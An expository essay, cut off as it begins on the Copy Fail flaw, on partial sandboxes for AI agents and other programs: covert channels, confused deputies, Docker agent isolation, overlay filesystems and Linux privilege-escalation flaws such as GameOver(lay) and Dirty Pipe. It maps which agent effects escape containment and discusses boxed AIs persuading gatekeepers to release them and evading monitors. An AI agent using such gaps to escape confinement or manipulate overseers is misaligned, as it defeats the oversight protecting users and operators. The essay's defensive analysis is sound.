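# Partial and asymmetric sandboxing: when isolation covers some operations and not others

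## What does a sandbox separate, and when is the separation only partial?

A sandbox is an environment that limits what a program can read, change or contact. Browsers use sandboxes to run web page code, phones use them to run apps, and malware analysts use them to open suspicious files. In each case, the sandbox is meant to contain any damage from a program that isn't trusted. Many AI agents now run in sandboxes too. These are AI models that act through tools such as a shell (a program that carries out typed commands), a file editor or a browser. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends explicit limits on every component that can execute, including a restricted view of the filesystem, bounded network access, and no credentials unless explicitly granted.

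Few sandboxes cut a program off completely, and a program cut off completely would be of little use. A channel is any route by which a sandboxed program can affect or learn about something outside, such as a file, a socket (an endpoint through which programs exchange data) or a network request. A partial sandbox restricts some channels and leaves others open, by design or by mistake. It is also asymmetric if it treats paired operations differently, for example by blocking writes but allowing reads. The word "sandboxed" covers everything from a program that can only compute to one that can edit its owner's files but cannot see the rest of the disk.

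### Where the boundary sits

A running program, called a process, can compute with its own memory. To open a file, send a message over the network or start another program, it needs the kernel, the core of the operating system, which does this work for every process on the machine. A process's request to the kernel is called a system call. *Access Control Fundamentals*, a textbook chapter, describes these requests in three parts: a subject (a user or process), an operation (such as read or write) and the object it applies to (such as a file or socket).

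The host is the machine and operating system outside the sandbox. A container is a group of processes that shares the host's kernel but has its own view of files, network and processes, which Linux provides through a feature called namespaces. A virtual machine, or VM, is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and software called a hypervisor separates it from the host. So a program in a container might escape through a defect in the host's kernel alone, while a program in a VM would normally have to get past the hypervisor too.

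### Operations against resources

A sandbox can be described as a table, since every request pairs an operation with an object. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, contains an early version in which the rows are subjects, the columns are objects, and each cell lists the operations that the subject may perform on the object. Here the sandboxed program is the only subject of interest, so it is more useful to make the rows operations. Local services here are programs on the host that accept requests from other programs, such as a database or a print queue.

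| Operation | Files | Memory | Network | Local services | Clipboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | View a document | Inspect another program's data | Receive a reply | Query a database | Paste |
| Write | Save a change | Alter another program's data | Send data out | Submit a print job | Copy |
| Delete | Remove a document | Discard a shared region | Remove a remote record | Cancel a job | Clear the contents |
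| Change metadata | Alter permissions or dates | Mark a region as writable | Alter routing settings | Alter who may use the service | Relabel the format |
| Execute | Run a script | Run code held in memory | Start a job on another machine | Have the service start a program | Almost no meaning |
| Connect | Open a shared folder | Attach to a shared region | Open a connection | Open a socket | Watch for changes |

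That makes thirty cells. Some matter far more than others, but each needs a decision, because otherwise the system applies whatever its default happens to be. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* argued that the default should be refusal, a principle it called fail-safe defaults, because mistakes are then easier to notice. If a designer leaves something out of a list of what a program may do, the program breaks and somebody complains, whereas an omission from a list of what it may not do may go unnoticed in normal use because everything still works.

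A recent specification comes close to being such a table. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) describes a sandbox for AI agents that work through a command line. Write W for the agent's workspace and R for a set of read-only locations. For the running program P and everything it starts, the specification guarantees that

writes(P) ⊆ W, reads(P) ⊆ W ∪ R, net(P) = ∅,

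together with a limit on running time. In words: the program changes nothing outside its workspace, reads only there and in the listed locations, and has no network. The kernel enforces the file rules location by location, so nobody has to guess in advance which shell commands are safe.

In that design, the program can read from more places than it can write to, which is a common choice. Saltzer and Schroeder sorted security violations into unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification, and unauthorized denial of use, and they pointed out that an intruder can modify information without ever seeing it. Blocking writes protects integrity, because the program can't change data outside the sandbox. Blocking reads protects secrecy, since a program can't pass on data it never had. A program with a read-only view of a folder of passwords can't alter them, but it can still read them.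 The time limit in the specification above is a modest defence against denial of use, which is easy to forget when thinking only of reads and writes.

A program that has read a secret but has no way to send anything out has not yet released it. The effect of a read cell on secrecy therefore also depends on every cell through which information might leave.

### Three classical principles

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives confidential data to a service written by somebody else. The service needs the data to do its job, so it must be allowed to read it. The confinement problem is to make sure that the service cannot transmit the data to anyone but the customer.

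Lampson listed ways a service could leak data to the service's owner. It could keep the data until the owner next calls it, save the data in a file the owner can open, or send the owner a message. Less obviously, the amount on the service's bill, which goes to the owner, can encode information. So can the load the service puts on the machine, which another program can observe as a slowdown. Lampson grouped these routes into storage channels (anything one program can write and another can later read), legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended for communication.

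One of Lampson's examples applies directly to asymmetric sandboxes, because it shows how a program with permission only to read can still send information out. Some systems refuse to let one program write a file while another is reading it. The service in this example can open and close a file to change whether another program's attempt to write to it succeeds, and the result conveys information. The file lock is the channel, and nothing controls who can observe it. Lampson's fix was to copy the file when a second program wants to write, so that the reader continues with the copy and the writer sees no sign of a reader.

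Lampson considered forbidding a confined program to call any other program, which would be enough to stop every leak. He dismissed this rule as impractical because even innocuous-looking requests to the operating system can leak information. He proposed instead that any program a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined itself. The trusted part, above all the operating system, must then block every channel, so someone has to list them. He doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. Where full enforcement costs too much, he suggested that the customer might knowingly accept a partial sandbox, allowing some leakage but limiting its rate.

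The central idea of Anderson's study is the reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the user or program may do. Under the study's requirements, the checking mechanism must be tamper-proof, always run, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. If the check is suspended for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard.

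Anderson illustrated this failure with a commercial system of the day. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the program relied on the supervisor (roughly, the kernel) for input and output. Most of the supervisor ran with the memory check switched off, so it acted for the user without the user's limits. The supervisor could not itself count as the monitor, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to test completely.

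Saltzer and Schroeder gave the second of Anderson's requirements the name still used for it, complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They meant this to hold during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. They were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. They also warned against mechanisms shared by many users, because each one could carry information between those users. A kernel that serves several containers is such a mechanism. They offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a violation is a reason to examine a design more closely but does not prove that it leaks.

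Even if each cell in a table like the one above is very likely to be closed, I think there can still be a fair chance that at least one is open. Suppose all thirty cells above should be closed, and each one is closed with probability 0.99, independently of the rest. The probability that all thirty are closed is then 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74. Raising that to 0.99 would require a probability of about 0.9997 for each cell. I assume independence only for illustration, since one kernel defect can open many cells at once, and one careful engineer can close many at once. With 0.99 for each cell, the probability that all thirty are closed could be anywhere from 0.70, if the failures never coincide, to 0.99, if they always do.

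### Four origins of partial isolation

Designers sometimes leave an operation open on purpose. Docker sells a product that runs each coding agent in its own small VM. According to Docker's documentation page *Isolation layers*, a process in a local sandbox can write text to the host's clipboard but cannot read the text already there. Reading images from the clipboard is a separate feature that the user has to turn on. Letting an agent write text to the clipboard is convenient, while letting it read the clipboard could expose the passwords and private messages people copy. Write access still weakens integrity, because the next thing the user pastes may have come from the sandboxed program. Docker therefore advises users to check the clipboard before pasting after they have run untrusted code.

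Other cells are open because the policy omits them. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016), a paper on testing artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's), gives examples that a policy about internet access would miss: radio interference from the hardware, deleted files that remain legible in a disk's free space, and information that persists from one test to the next. Docker documents a more everyday case. Through a hard link, a file can have two names, one inside the shared workspace and one outside it. Docker's access policy checks only the workspace name, so an agent can read and modify a file that also belongs to a folder nobody shared. Mounting the repository read-only stops writes through that workspace.

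A sandbox can also be partial because of a defect, where the policy is right but the mechanism fails to carry it out. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes Janus, an early sandbox that intercepted system calls and checked the file names in them. The kernel then read the name again, with no further check. If the name had come to refer to a different file by then, the kernel operated on that file instead of the one Janus had approved. In a later system, Ostia, a trusted process made the sensitive calls on the program's behalf, an arrangement now known as a broker. Virtual machines have defects too. Babcock and colleagues noted in 2016 that researchers were still finding flaws in leading products through which a program inside could reach the host.

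Finally, a sandbox can block every operation it is meant to block and still fail to contain a program, because something outside the sandbox acts on the program's behalf. The standard example comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). At Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, a compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the compiler's directory. The user presumably had no permission to write there, but the compiler did, and the billing information was lost. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler was authorized, and could not determine whose authority the compiler was using. Tymshare first let the compiler specify which of its two authorities it was using, but this soon proved too limited. Hardy preferred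 capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The compiler would then write the user's output only with a token from the user.

It helps to distinguish these origins because they need different repairs. A patch fixes a defect but won't help with a clipboard rule that works as intended. An omission needs a new rule. With a confused deputy, the program that needs changing is outside the sandbox, and the sandbox's developers may not control it.

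### An agent tidies a repository

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a code repository by reformatting the files, deleting dead code, and running the tests. Docker's documentation is detailed enough to determine which of the likely effects are contained. It describes two ways of sharing a repository. The ordinary launch command sets up a direct mount, in which the agent works on the user's own files. In clone mode, the agent can read the user's files but edits a private copy inside the VM, and the user later fetches the results.

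Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and a Git hook is a script that Git runs automatically at certain moments, such as when the user records a change. An SSH agent, which is unrelated to AI agents, holds a user's private keys and signs data with them on request. A tool server is a program that provides extra functions to an AI agent. Tool servers that the user registers locally run on the host.

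| Effect of the agent's work | Direct mount | Clone mode |
|---|---|---|
| Installs a formatting tool in the VM | Contained | Contained |
| Builds a container for the tests | Contained | Contained |
| Rewrites and deletes source files | Not contained | Contained until the user merges the work |
| Changes a build file | Not contained | Contained until the user merges the work |
| Changes a Git hook | Not contained | Contained |
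| Reads a password file in the repository folder | Not contained | Not contained |
| Contacts a permitted site | Not contained | Not contained |
| Contacts any other site | Contained | Contained |
| Has the user's SSH agent sign something | Not contained | Not contained |
| Calls a tool server on the host | Not contained | Not contained |
| Copies text to the clipboard | Not contained | Not contained |
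| Reads text from the clipboard | Contained | Contained |

Clone mode changes three of the twelve rows, all of them writes to the repository. Docker describes the mode as protecting against modification but not inspection. The password file remains readable even if Git does not track it, because the read-only mount covers the whole folder.

The private keys in the signing row never enter the sandbox, so they stay secret, but with SSH forwarding on, as it is by default, any process inside can get a signature made with them. Similarly, a proxy on the host adds the AI provider's access key to the agent's outgoing requests, so that key never enters the VM. Both mechanisms let processes inside use a key without obtaining it, which makes them deputies in Hardy's sense, though not necessarily confused ones.

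When the agent edits a build file or Git hook under a direct mount, the edit at first only changes the file. It takes effect later, when the user builds the project or commits a change and the host runs the altered file with the user's own privileges. Docker recommends treating such files like a contribution from an untrusted stranger and reviewing them before they run. It also notes that changes to hooks do not appear in `git diff`, so a user who reads the diff carefully can still miss them.

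### Boxing, and what it assumes

Everything so far applies to any untrusted program. Writers on AI safety adopted the idea, which they call boxing, for the more ambitious purpose of limiting the harm an AI system can do by confining it rather than relying on its own conduct. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analysed the Oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions, and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous.

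An Oracle's box is partial by design because it has to let answers out. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion paper, locates most of the danger in that channel, since a persuasive system could talk its keepers into releasing it. The paper cites role-playing experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played the boxed AI and persuaded the human gatekeeper to release it in three of five attempts. With so few attempts and a person playing the AI, the experiments show that such persuasion can happen but are weak evidence of how often it would. Restricting the Oracle's answers, for example to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", slows manipulation but doesn't rule it out. The paper still favours boxing, arguing that a good physical box removes every escape route except persuasion and that imperfect precautions are useful when others are layered on top.

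Babcock and colleagues treated the box as an engineering problem. Their container would prevent unintended input and output, keep logs out of the AI's control, stop the system when a check fails, make runs reproducible, restore the hardware to a clean state after each test, and keep simultaneous tests from communicating. Disconnecting the computer from the network meets only some of these requirements, since it doesn't protect the integrity of the test data. No software available in 2016 met them all, and they proposed overlapping layers so that a single flaw would not allow an escape. They wrote that restricting an AI to multiple-choice answers is effective but severely hampers the system's usefulness. Lampson offered his customer the same trade-off between isolation and usefulness, and it is why working sandboxes still have openings.

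Anyone who relies on a sandbox assumes that its boundary covers every effect the agent can have, that whatever the boundary lets through is harmless, that nothing outside acts on what the agent leaves behind, and that somebody notices a failure.

Recent designs for agents state the assumption about effects openly. *Kairos* (2026) allows for a fully hostile agent and guarantees that every effect leaving the isolated environment passes through a monitor. The guarantee holds only if the isolation layer, the host and the monitor are correct, and if the company that supplies the AI model does not collude with an attacker, because the channel to that company counts as internal. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) states that mediation is complete only if the agent has no other way to act. Even a flawless monitor can therefore miss effects that the agent produces by another route.

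Harmlessness is harder to establish, because it depends on what is outside the sandbox as well as on the channel. A permitted request, a signature or a line of text on the clipboard can do damage, depending on who receives it and what they do next. The same is true of anything the agent leaves behind. *Names Are Not Objects* points to public escapes in which files in an agent's workspace later ran outside the sandbox that had confined its commands. The build file in the example above could do the same without the agent breaking any rule.

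Lampson observed that a service that computes the wrong answer leaves the customer with evidence, while one that leaks data generally leaves none. For this reason, Babcock and colleagues wanted tripwires, runtime checks that halt the system, placed where the AI could neither remove them nor inspect them in detail. Saltzer and Schroeder had considered reliable records of a breach as a simpler substitute for preventing one, but found that computer systems rarely used them because a clever attacker can undo both the damage and the stored record of tampering.

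## Does a layered filesystem keep every change inside?

Docker's clone mode gives an agent a private copy of the repository, so deleting the copy undoes the agent's changes. Copying a whole project for every session wastes time and disk space, since most of the files never change. An overlay filesystem gets nearly the same result by copying a file only when a program first tries to change it (copy-on-write). Containers commonly use overlays to share one set of base files, and developers have begun to build them specifically for agents.

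In the best-known overlay flaws on Linux, the overlay kept edited contents away from the original files, but the privilege attached to certain files escaped. An overlay also doesn't contain effects other than changes to files.

### Layers, copies and whiteouts

Brown's *Overlay Filesystem*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, describes two directory trees that programs see as one. The lower tree can be read-only, and several overlays can share it. The upper tree is normally writable and belongs to a single overlay. Someone must first mount the overlay, attaching it at a point in the directory tree where programs will find it.

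When a program asks for a name, the kernel looks in both trees. If both contain it, the upper file hides the lower one, unless both are directories, in which case the kernel merges their lists of names. Let U be the set of files in an upper directory, L the set in the matching lower directory, and W the set of lower names that programs have deleted. The merged directory then contains

U ∪ (L \ W).

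The kernel cannot remove anything from the lower tree, so when a program deletes a lower file, the kernel records the deletion by putting a marker called a whiteout in the upper tree. Later lookups find the whiteout and ignore the lower file, and the whiteout never appears in a listing. To hide everything in a lower directory at once, the kernel marks the upper directory of the same name as opaque.

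The first attempt to change a lower file triggers a copy-up. The kernel makes sure the containing directory exists in the upper tree and creates a file there with the same owner, permissions and modification time. It then copies the data and, last, any extended attributes, which are extra labels that Linux stores with a file. From then on, programs work directly on the upper copy. Opening a lower file for writing triggers a copy-up even if the program never writes anything.

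Creating a hard link also triggers a copy-up, but creating a symbolic link does not. A file's metadata includes a count of its names, so adding a hard link modifies the file. A symbolic link is a separate file that holds the path of another, so the kernel can create it in the upper tree without changing the original.

If a lower file has two names (hard links) and a program edits it through one of them, the copy-up breaks the link unless the `index` option is on. The program then sees the edited copy under one name and the original under the other. This can confuse software that expects both names to show the same contents, but it is good for isolation because the edit goes to the upper copy. Under Docker's direct mount, an edit through a hard link could change a file in a folder that nobody had shared.

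Here is what happens to one file that starts in the lower layer.

| Step | Lower layer | Upper layer | What a program sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Original | Nothing | Original |
| Edit | Original | Full copy with the edit | Edited file |
| Change permissions | Original with old permissions | Copy with new permissions | Edited file with new permissions |
| Delete | Original | Whiteout | No file |

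If the user now discards the upper layer, the original comes back with its old contents and permissions.

The order of the steps matters when the metadata-only copy-up option is on. If the permission change comes first, the kernel copies only the metadata, so the upper file holds the new permissions but no data. A program that reads the file gets its permissions from the upper layer and its contents from the lower one. The kernel copies the data when a program opens the file for writing. Brown warns against this option when either layer comes from an untrusted source, because an attacker could prepare an upper file that gives access to a lower file of their choice. On a local system, only an administrator can set the attributes involved, but a removable drive could arrive with them already set.

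### Where an overlay behaves differently from an ordinary filesystem

Brown lists three cases in which an overlay departs from POSIX, the standard that describes how files should behave on Unix-like systems.

An ordinary filesystem records when a program last read a file. An overlay does not update that time for a file in the lower layer, so reading leaves the lower layer unchanged. This also removes a small storage channel of the kind Lampson worried about. But if someone later investigates what an agent read, those reads will not appear in the access times.

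The second case involves memory mapping, which lets a program read a file as if it were in the program's own memory. If a program opens a lower file only for reading and maps it, and the file then changes, the mapping still shows the old contents. The lower layer remains safe, but a monitor that relied on such a mapping would check an outdated version.

Linux normally blocks opening a program file for writing while the program is running, but an overlay allows it if the file is in the lower layer. This matters little for isolation because the edit goes to a copy.

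Two other points in Brown's account seem more important to me than anything on that list. First, the device and file numbers that programs often use to identify a file can change during the file's life in some configurations. A monitor that used them to record which file it had approved could then lose track of it. Second, nobody may change the underlying layers while the overlay is mounted. If somebody does, the overlay won't crash, but its behaviour is undefined. This is awkward for a user who wants to keep working on a project while an agent works in an overlay on top of it.

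### Two permission checks

An overlay acts on files for many processes, using the access of whoever mounted it. Brown sets out three rules for this: a permission check should give the same answer before and after a copy-up, the process that mounts the overlay must not gain privileges by doing so, and other processes may gain some.

The kernel makes two checks on every access to a file in the overlay. First, it checks whether the requesting process may use the file as it appears in the overlay, based on the file's owner, group and permissions and any system-wide policy. Second, it checks whether the mounter, the process that mounted the overlay, could carry out the real operation on the underlying layer. For the second check, it normally uses credentials it saved when the mounter set up the overlay.

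The third rule, as Brown wrote in the documentation for an earlier kernel, is that a "non-mounting task MAY gain additional privileges" compared with direct access to the layers. This can happen when the lower layer is on a network file server that enforces its own permissions. The kernel first checks the permissions it can see, then checks again using the mounter's credentials, so a user whom the server would refuse may still get access.

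This makes the overlay a deputy in Hardy's sense. The second check prevents callers from gaining more authority through the overlay than the mounter has, which matters if the mounter is an ordinary user. But Brown notes that the saved credentials are normally sufficient for every operation, in which case nearly all refusals come from the first check.

Brown also says the permissions should come out as if the mounter had copied the whole lower tree to the upper one in advance, preserving owners and permissions, and everyone had then worked in the copy. So a copy-up should never produce a file that the mounter could not have made by ordinary copying.

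### Files that kept privileges they should have lost

Linux can attach privileges to a program file in two ways. A setuid program runs with its owner's privileges, whoever starts it, so one owned by the administrator runs with the administrator's powers. File capabilities, which are unrelated to the capabilities Hardy preferred, similarly grant selected administrator powers, and Linux stores them in an extended attribute.

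Linux also has ways to limit these privileges. The nosuid mount option makes the kernel ignore setuid markings on files in the mounted filesystem. A user namespace lets a process act as administrator inside the namespace without having those powers outside it, so a capability that process gives a file should work only inside the namespace.

In *Ubuntu Linux kernel overlayfs fs caps privilege escalation*, Beattie (2021) disclosed a flaw in Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, in April 2021. Beattie worked at Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu. The flaw is now listed as CVE-2021-3493 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Ubuntu let ordinary users create user namespaces, and a change specific to Ubuntu let them mount overlays. The overlay did not properly check file capabilities against the user namespace, so an ordinary user could gain elevated privileges on the machine.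 The fix moved the step that confines a capability to its namespace into the kernel's general function for setting extended attributes.

The main Linux kernel avoided this flaw because its developers added the fix in version 5.10, before they let ordinary users mount overlays in version 5.11. Ubuntu had allowed such mounts before the fix existed. Attackers did use the flaw, and CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, records that it was added to a list of known exploited vulnerabilities in October 2022.

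The 5.11 change had its own flaw, CVE-2023-0386, and this time the main kernel was vulnerable too. NVD's *CVE-2023-0386*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a user copying a privileged file from a nosuid mount into another mount. The kernel ignored the file's setuid marking on the first mount but honoured it on the second, so an ordinary user could again gain privileges.

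The missing check concerned the file's owner. A user namespace has a table that matches user identities inside it to identities outside. If a file's owner has no entry in the mounter's table, the mounter should not be able to create files owned by that user, but the copy-up did so. In *ovl*, the note that accompanies the fix, Szeredi applied Brown's comparison almost word for word, arguing that the copy-up should fail because an ordinary copy by the mounter would fail. The fix is slightly stricter than ordinary copying in one case, which Szeredi accepted for consistency and simplicity.

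The fix added only four lines of code. In *CVE-2023-0386*, a message to Ubuntu's kernel developers, Cascardo (2023) listed its drawback as some copy-ups failing, which prevents certain operations. Old machines remained a target. According to the CVE Program's *CVE-2023-0386* (2023), the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in June 2025, more than two years after the flaw was published.

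### How three harmless changes combined

Later in 2023, the security company Wiz reported two more flaws in Ubuntu's overlay, CVE-2023-2640 and CVE-2023-32629, under the joint name GameOver(lay). Wiz's *GameOver(lay)* traces them through three changes by two groups of developers:

- In January 2018, Ubuntu's developers switched their overlay code from the kernel's general function for setting extended attributes to a more internal one. This posed no risk at the time.
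- In December 2020, Linux developers put the protection against CVE-2021-3493 into the general function. Ubuntu's overlay code was no longer using that function, so one route stayed unprotected.
- In April 2022, further changes to the Linux overlay code opened a second route with the same root cause, this time through metadata-only copy-up.

None of these changes was a mistake on its own. The Linux developers put a sensible check where their own code would always reach it, but Ubuntu's code bypassed it. This is a failure of complete mediation, and it would have been hard to find by reviewing any one of the three changes.

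The contents of the files stayed in their proper layers, but the copied file kept capabilities that should have worked only inside a user namespace. These gave whoever ran it powers close to an administrator's. Wiz estimated that the flaws left about 40% of Ubuntu's cloud workloads vulnerable, a figure that does not measure how many were attacked. Ubuntu's *USN-6250-1* (2023), a security notice dated 25 July, attributes both flaws to the overlay's failure to perform permission checks properly. Users had to install a new kernel and restart.

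Ubuntu's notice refers to a "local attacker", someone who can already run programs on the machine. An agent with a shell can do this, so the requirement is less reassuring on a machine that runs agents than on a laptop with one user. Whether a particular agent could have reached these flaws would depend on whether its sandbox let it create user namespaces and mount overlays.

### Flaws found since

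Some overlay flaws from 2025 don't fit this pattern. Intruder's *CVE-2025-21887* (2025) describes a memory error in which the kernel used memory it had already freed. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-37863* describes a crash caused by an arrangement of layers that the code didn't handle. Neither description mentions privileges crossing from one layer to another.

Two flaws published in 2026 are closer to the earlier ones because both involve the kernel getting one of Brown's two permission checks wrong. The first involves SELinux, which enforces an administrator's policy on top of Linux's ordinary file permissions. NVD's *CVE-2026-46054*, published in May, explains that SELinux was supposed to check both the requesting process's access to the overlay file and the mounter's access to the underlying one. It did not do this properly when a program mapped a file into memory or changed the protection on mapped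 memory. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-46054* says the flaw could allow unauthorized access to files in the overlay. The fix adds the missing check for mapping and gives SELinux the information it needs to check protection changes.

In August, NVD's *CVE-2026-68448* described a flaw in copying directly between two overlays. The kernel checked permission to read the source file using the credentials of whoever had mounted the destination. It could therefore refuse a copy it should have allowed, or let a program read a file it should not have been able to read. The kernel now also checks the credentials of whoever mounted the source. Its developers did not fix the wrongful refusals, because a program can fall back on ordinary copying. Hardy's compiler had the same problem, because it held authority from two parties and used the wrong party's.

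All these flaws involve the kernel acting on a file for a program. Flaws in the page cache, the kernel's shared in-memory copy of file contents, are different because they can change what programs read from a lower file without a copy-up.

### Overlays built for agents

AgentFS, from the database company Turso, applies the same idea to coding agents. In *AgentFS with copy-on-write overlay filesystem*, the lower layer is the user's real project and the upper layer is a database. When the agent reads a file, AgentFS looks in the database first and then in the project. When the agent edits a file, AgentFS copies the whole file into the database and changes the copy. It records deletions in a table of whiteouts. Turso demonstrates this by asking an agent to delete a project's README file. Git then shows the deletion inside the agent's session but no changes on the host.

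The changes usually take up little storage. In Turso's example, a 10 GB project with 1 MB of changes takes up about 1 MB in the database. Since AgentFS copies whole files, a one-line edit to a very large file would take up much more.

Under the reading rule, if the user keeps working during the session, the agent would see the user's new version of any file the agent hadn't edited, but its own older copy of any file it had. These files might not work together.

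Turso says the overlay alone does not stop an agent from writing elsewhere on the disk. On Linux, AgentFS adds user and mount namespaces that make everything outside the project read-only, with exceptions. In Turso's example, the exceptions include the agent's settings and the directories for locally installed programs and packages. Temporary files and several special system directories also stay writable. Edits in the exempt directories go straight to the host's files, so discarding the database does not undo them.

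Turso calls the result "complete isolation", which is too strong, since Turso also writes on the same page that the agent "can read everything". AgentFS is an asymmetric sandbox that captures or blocks most writes and leaves reads open. The namespaces Turso lists also do not include the network namespace.

harn-vm, a runtime for programs that can call language models, includes a much narrower overlay. The overlay is part of a test system and is meant to let a program run without changing the files it works on. In harn_vm's *overlay_fs.rs*, it keeps writes and deletions in memory and can list them at the end of the run, so the user can apply or discard them.

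According to the opening comment in the source code, the overlay intercepts only the file functions in the language's standard library: reading, writing, appending, checking whether a file exists, removing, copying, renaming, listing and creating directories. The comment also states that "Metadata still falls through to the underlying fs". So a program could delete a file in the overlay, request its metadata, and receive the metadata of the real file, which is still there. The final list has entries only for files that the program added, modified or deleted, so it cannot show a change of permissions.

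The overlay also covers only one directory. Reads, writes and deletions anywhere else deliberately go to the real filesystem, so that the runtime's own caches and session records keep working. These limits are reasonable in a testing tool, but they would make the overlay a poor basis for confining an untrusted agent. Someone who read only the phrase "copy-on-write filesystem overlay" might not see why, because the kernel's overlay handles every file operation that reaches its mount, whichever program makes it, while harn-vm's handles only operations made through a list of functions.

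### Effects that discarding the upper layer does not undo

Suppose an agent in an overlay runs a project's tests, and one test creates an account on a remote server and saves the account number in a local file. Discarding the upper layer deletes the file, but the account still exists and the user has no local record of it. The overlay handles only file operations, and network requests pass through a different part of the kernel.

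Messages to other processes work in much the same way. A program can reach a database server through a socket that has a name in the filesystem, but the kernel passes the program's data to the server without storing it in a file. If the agent asks a server on the host to delete a table, the server changes its own files, outside the overlay and with its own authority. If the server ran inside the overlay and kept its files there, discarding the upper layer would restore the table. The changes an overlay can undo therefore depend on which programs run inside it, as well as on which directories it covers.

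Reads are the hardest operations to reverse because they change no file that could be restored. Copy-on-write leaves the lower files readable so that programs can use them without copying them first. If an agent reads a password from one of these files, discarding the upper layer deletes any copy the agent saved there, but not a copy in its working memory or one it has already sent over the network.

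## How can a file that is read-only still be changed?

Programs that read the same lower file in an overlay share one copy on disk and, through the kernel's page cache, one copy in memory. Between 2016 and 2026, researchers disclosed flaws that let a program change shared memory it was only allowed to read. With the 2026 flaws, other programs could read or run the altered copy in memory while the file on disk stayed the same.

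### One cached copy, many readers

The kernel manages memory in blocks called pages, typically 4,096 bytes each. The Linux kernel documentation's *Concepts overview* explains that when a program reads a file, the kernel puts the data in the page cache so that later reads don't have to wait for the disk. An ordinary write also goes to the cache first. The kernel marks the changed page as dirty, meaning that the disk holds an older version, and updates the disk before reusing that memory. It can drop an unmarked page at any time because it can reread the data from the disk.

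In memory, copy-on-write works on single pages rather than whole files. If a process has loaded a file into memory for private use and tries to change a page, the kernel first copies the page and gives that process the copy.

Suppose an operator starts containers A and B from the same image, which is the read-only set of files a container begins with, and both run the same program from it. Docker gives each container its own writable layer on top of the shared image. According to Docker's *OverlayFS storage driver*, containers that access the same file also share a single page cache entry for it. If A edits the program in the ordinary way, the overlay copies the file into A's writable layer and B keeps the original. But if A could alter the cached page directly, B would run the altered program.

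### Where the kernel checks permission

When a program opens a file, the kernel checks the file's permissions and returns a handle that records whether the program may read, write or both. Writing through a read-only handle fails. If the program maps the file into memory, the kernel marks the pages as read-only in the program's page table, which matches the program's addresses to physical memory. The processor then blocks the program from writing to those pages.

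These checks don't cover the kernel's own code, which writes to memory on a program's behalf when, for example, it encrypts data or prepares a network packet. This code often receives only a location and a length, without any record of which file the memory belongs to or whether the program may change it. Checking file permissions at every such step would be slow. Even translating a program's address into a physical one takes long enough that processors cache the results.

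The kernel checks permission at the file interface, but after that it relies on a convention that code must copy shared memory before writing to it. This falls short of complete mediation because the protection depends heavily on programmers throughout the kernel remembering the convention.

Copying file data takes time, so developers have reason to avoid it. A passage quoted in *A security bug in AEAD sockets* (2026), an article on the Linux news site LWN, describes one shortcut that moves file data around the kernel by passing references to cached pages. These references point to the same physical memory that the kernel uses whenever any program reads or runs the file. *Copy Fail's Descendants*, from the security company VulnCheck, calls the shortcut a legitimate optimization. It is harmless if the receiving code only reads the pages.

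### Dirty COW and Dirty Pipe

Dirty COW (CVE-2016-5195), disclosed in October 2016, was a flaw in copy-on-write. NVD's *CVE-2016-5195* describes a race condition that let a user write to a read-only memory mapping. A race condition is a fault that depends on the timing of two operations. The kernel should have put the change in a private copy, but with the wrong timing it could change the original.

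An ordinary user could gain an administrator's powers this way, and attackers were already doing so when the flaw became public. *Linux kernel memory subsystem copy on write mechanism contains a race condition* (2016), a note from the CERT Coordination Center, a US organisation that helps coordinate the disclosure of software flaws, traced the flaw back to kernel version 2.6.22. Versions 4.8.3, 4.7.9 and 4.4.26 contained the fix.

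Dirty Pipe (CVE-2022-0847) became public on 7 March 2022. A pipe carries data from one program to another. To avoid copying a file's data, the kernel can put a reference to the file's cached page in the pipe. Each pipe entry has flags, one of which lets the kernel add new data to the existing page. According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2022-002 Dirty Pipe* (2022), the kernel failed to clear old flags when it set up a new entry. A leftover flag could therefore let a program's data overwrite part of a cached file.

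According to Red Hat, ordinary permissions, access control lists, SELinux, the immutable file setting and read-only mounts all failed to stop this write. They control requests to open or change a file, but the kernel treated this write as an addition to a pipe.

Like GameOver(lay), Dirty Pipe resulted from more than one change to the code. Ubuntu's *DirtyPipe* explains that kernels from 4.9 reused pipe entries without clearing their flags, but the known attack also needed a flag introduced in 5.8. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 had the underlying flaw but not the second change, so the known attacks did not work on it. Ubuntu could not offer a workaround because the fault was in core kernel code, but it released fixed kernels the day after disclosure.

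A change made through Dirty Pipe could also reach the disk. If the kernel was already going to save the page, it would save the altered contents.

### Copy Fail

The security company Theori disclosed Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) on 29 April 2026. CERT Coordination Center's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) credits the discovery to Taeyang Lee of Theori, with help from Xint Code, the company's AI tool for finding flaws in source code. The note doesn't specify how much the tool contributed.

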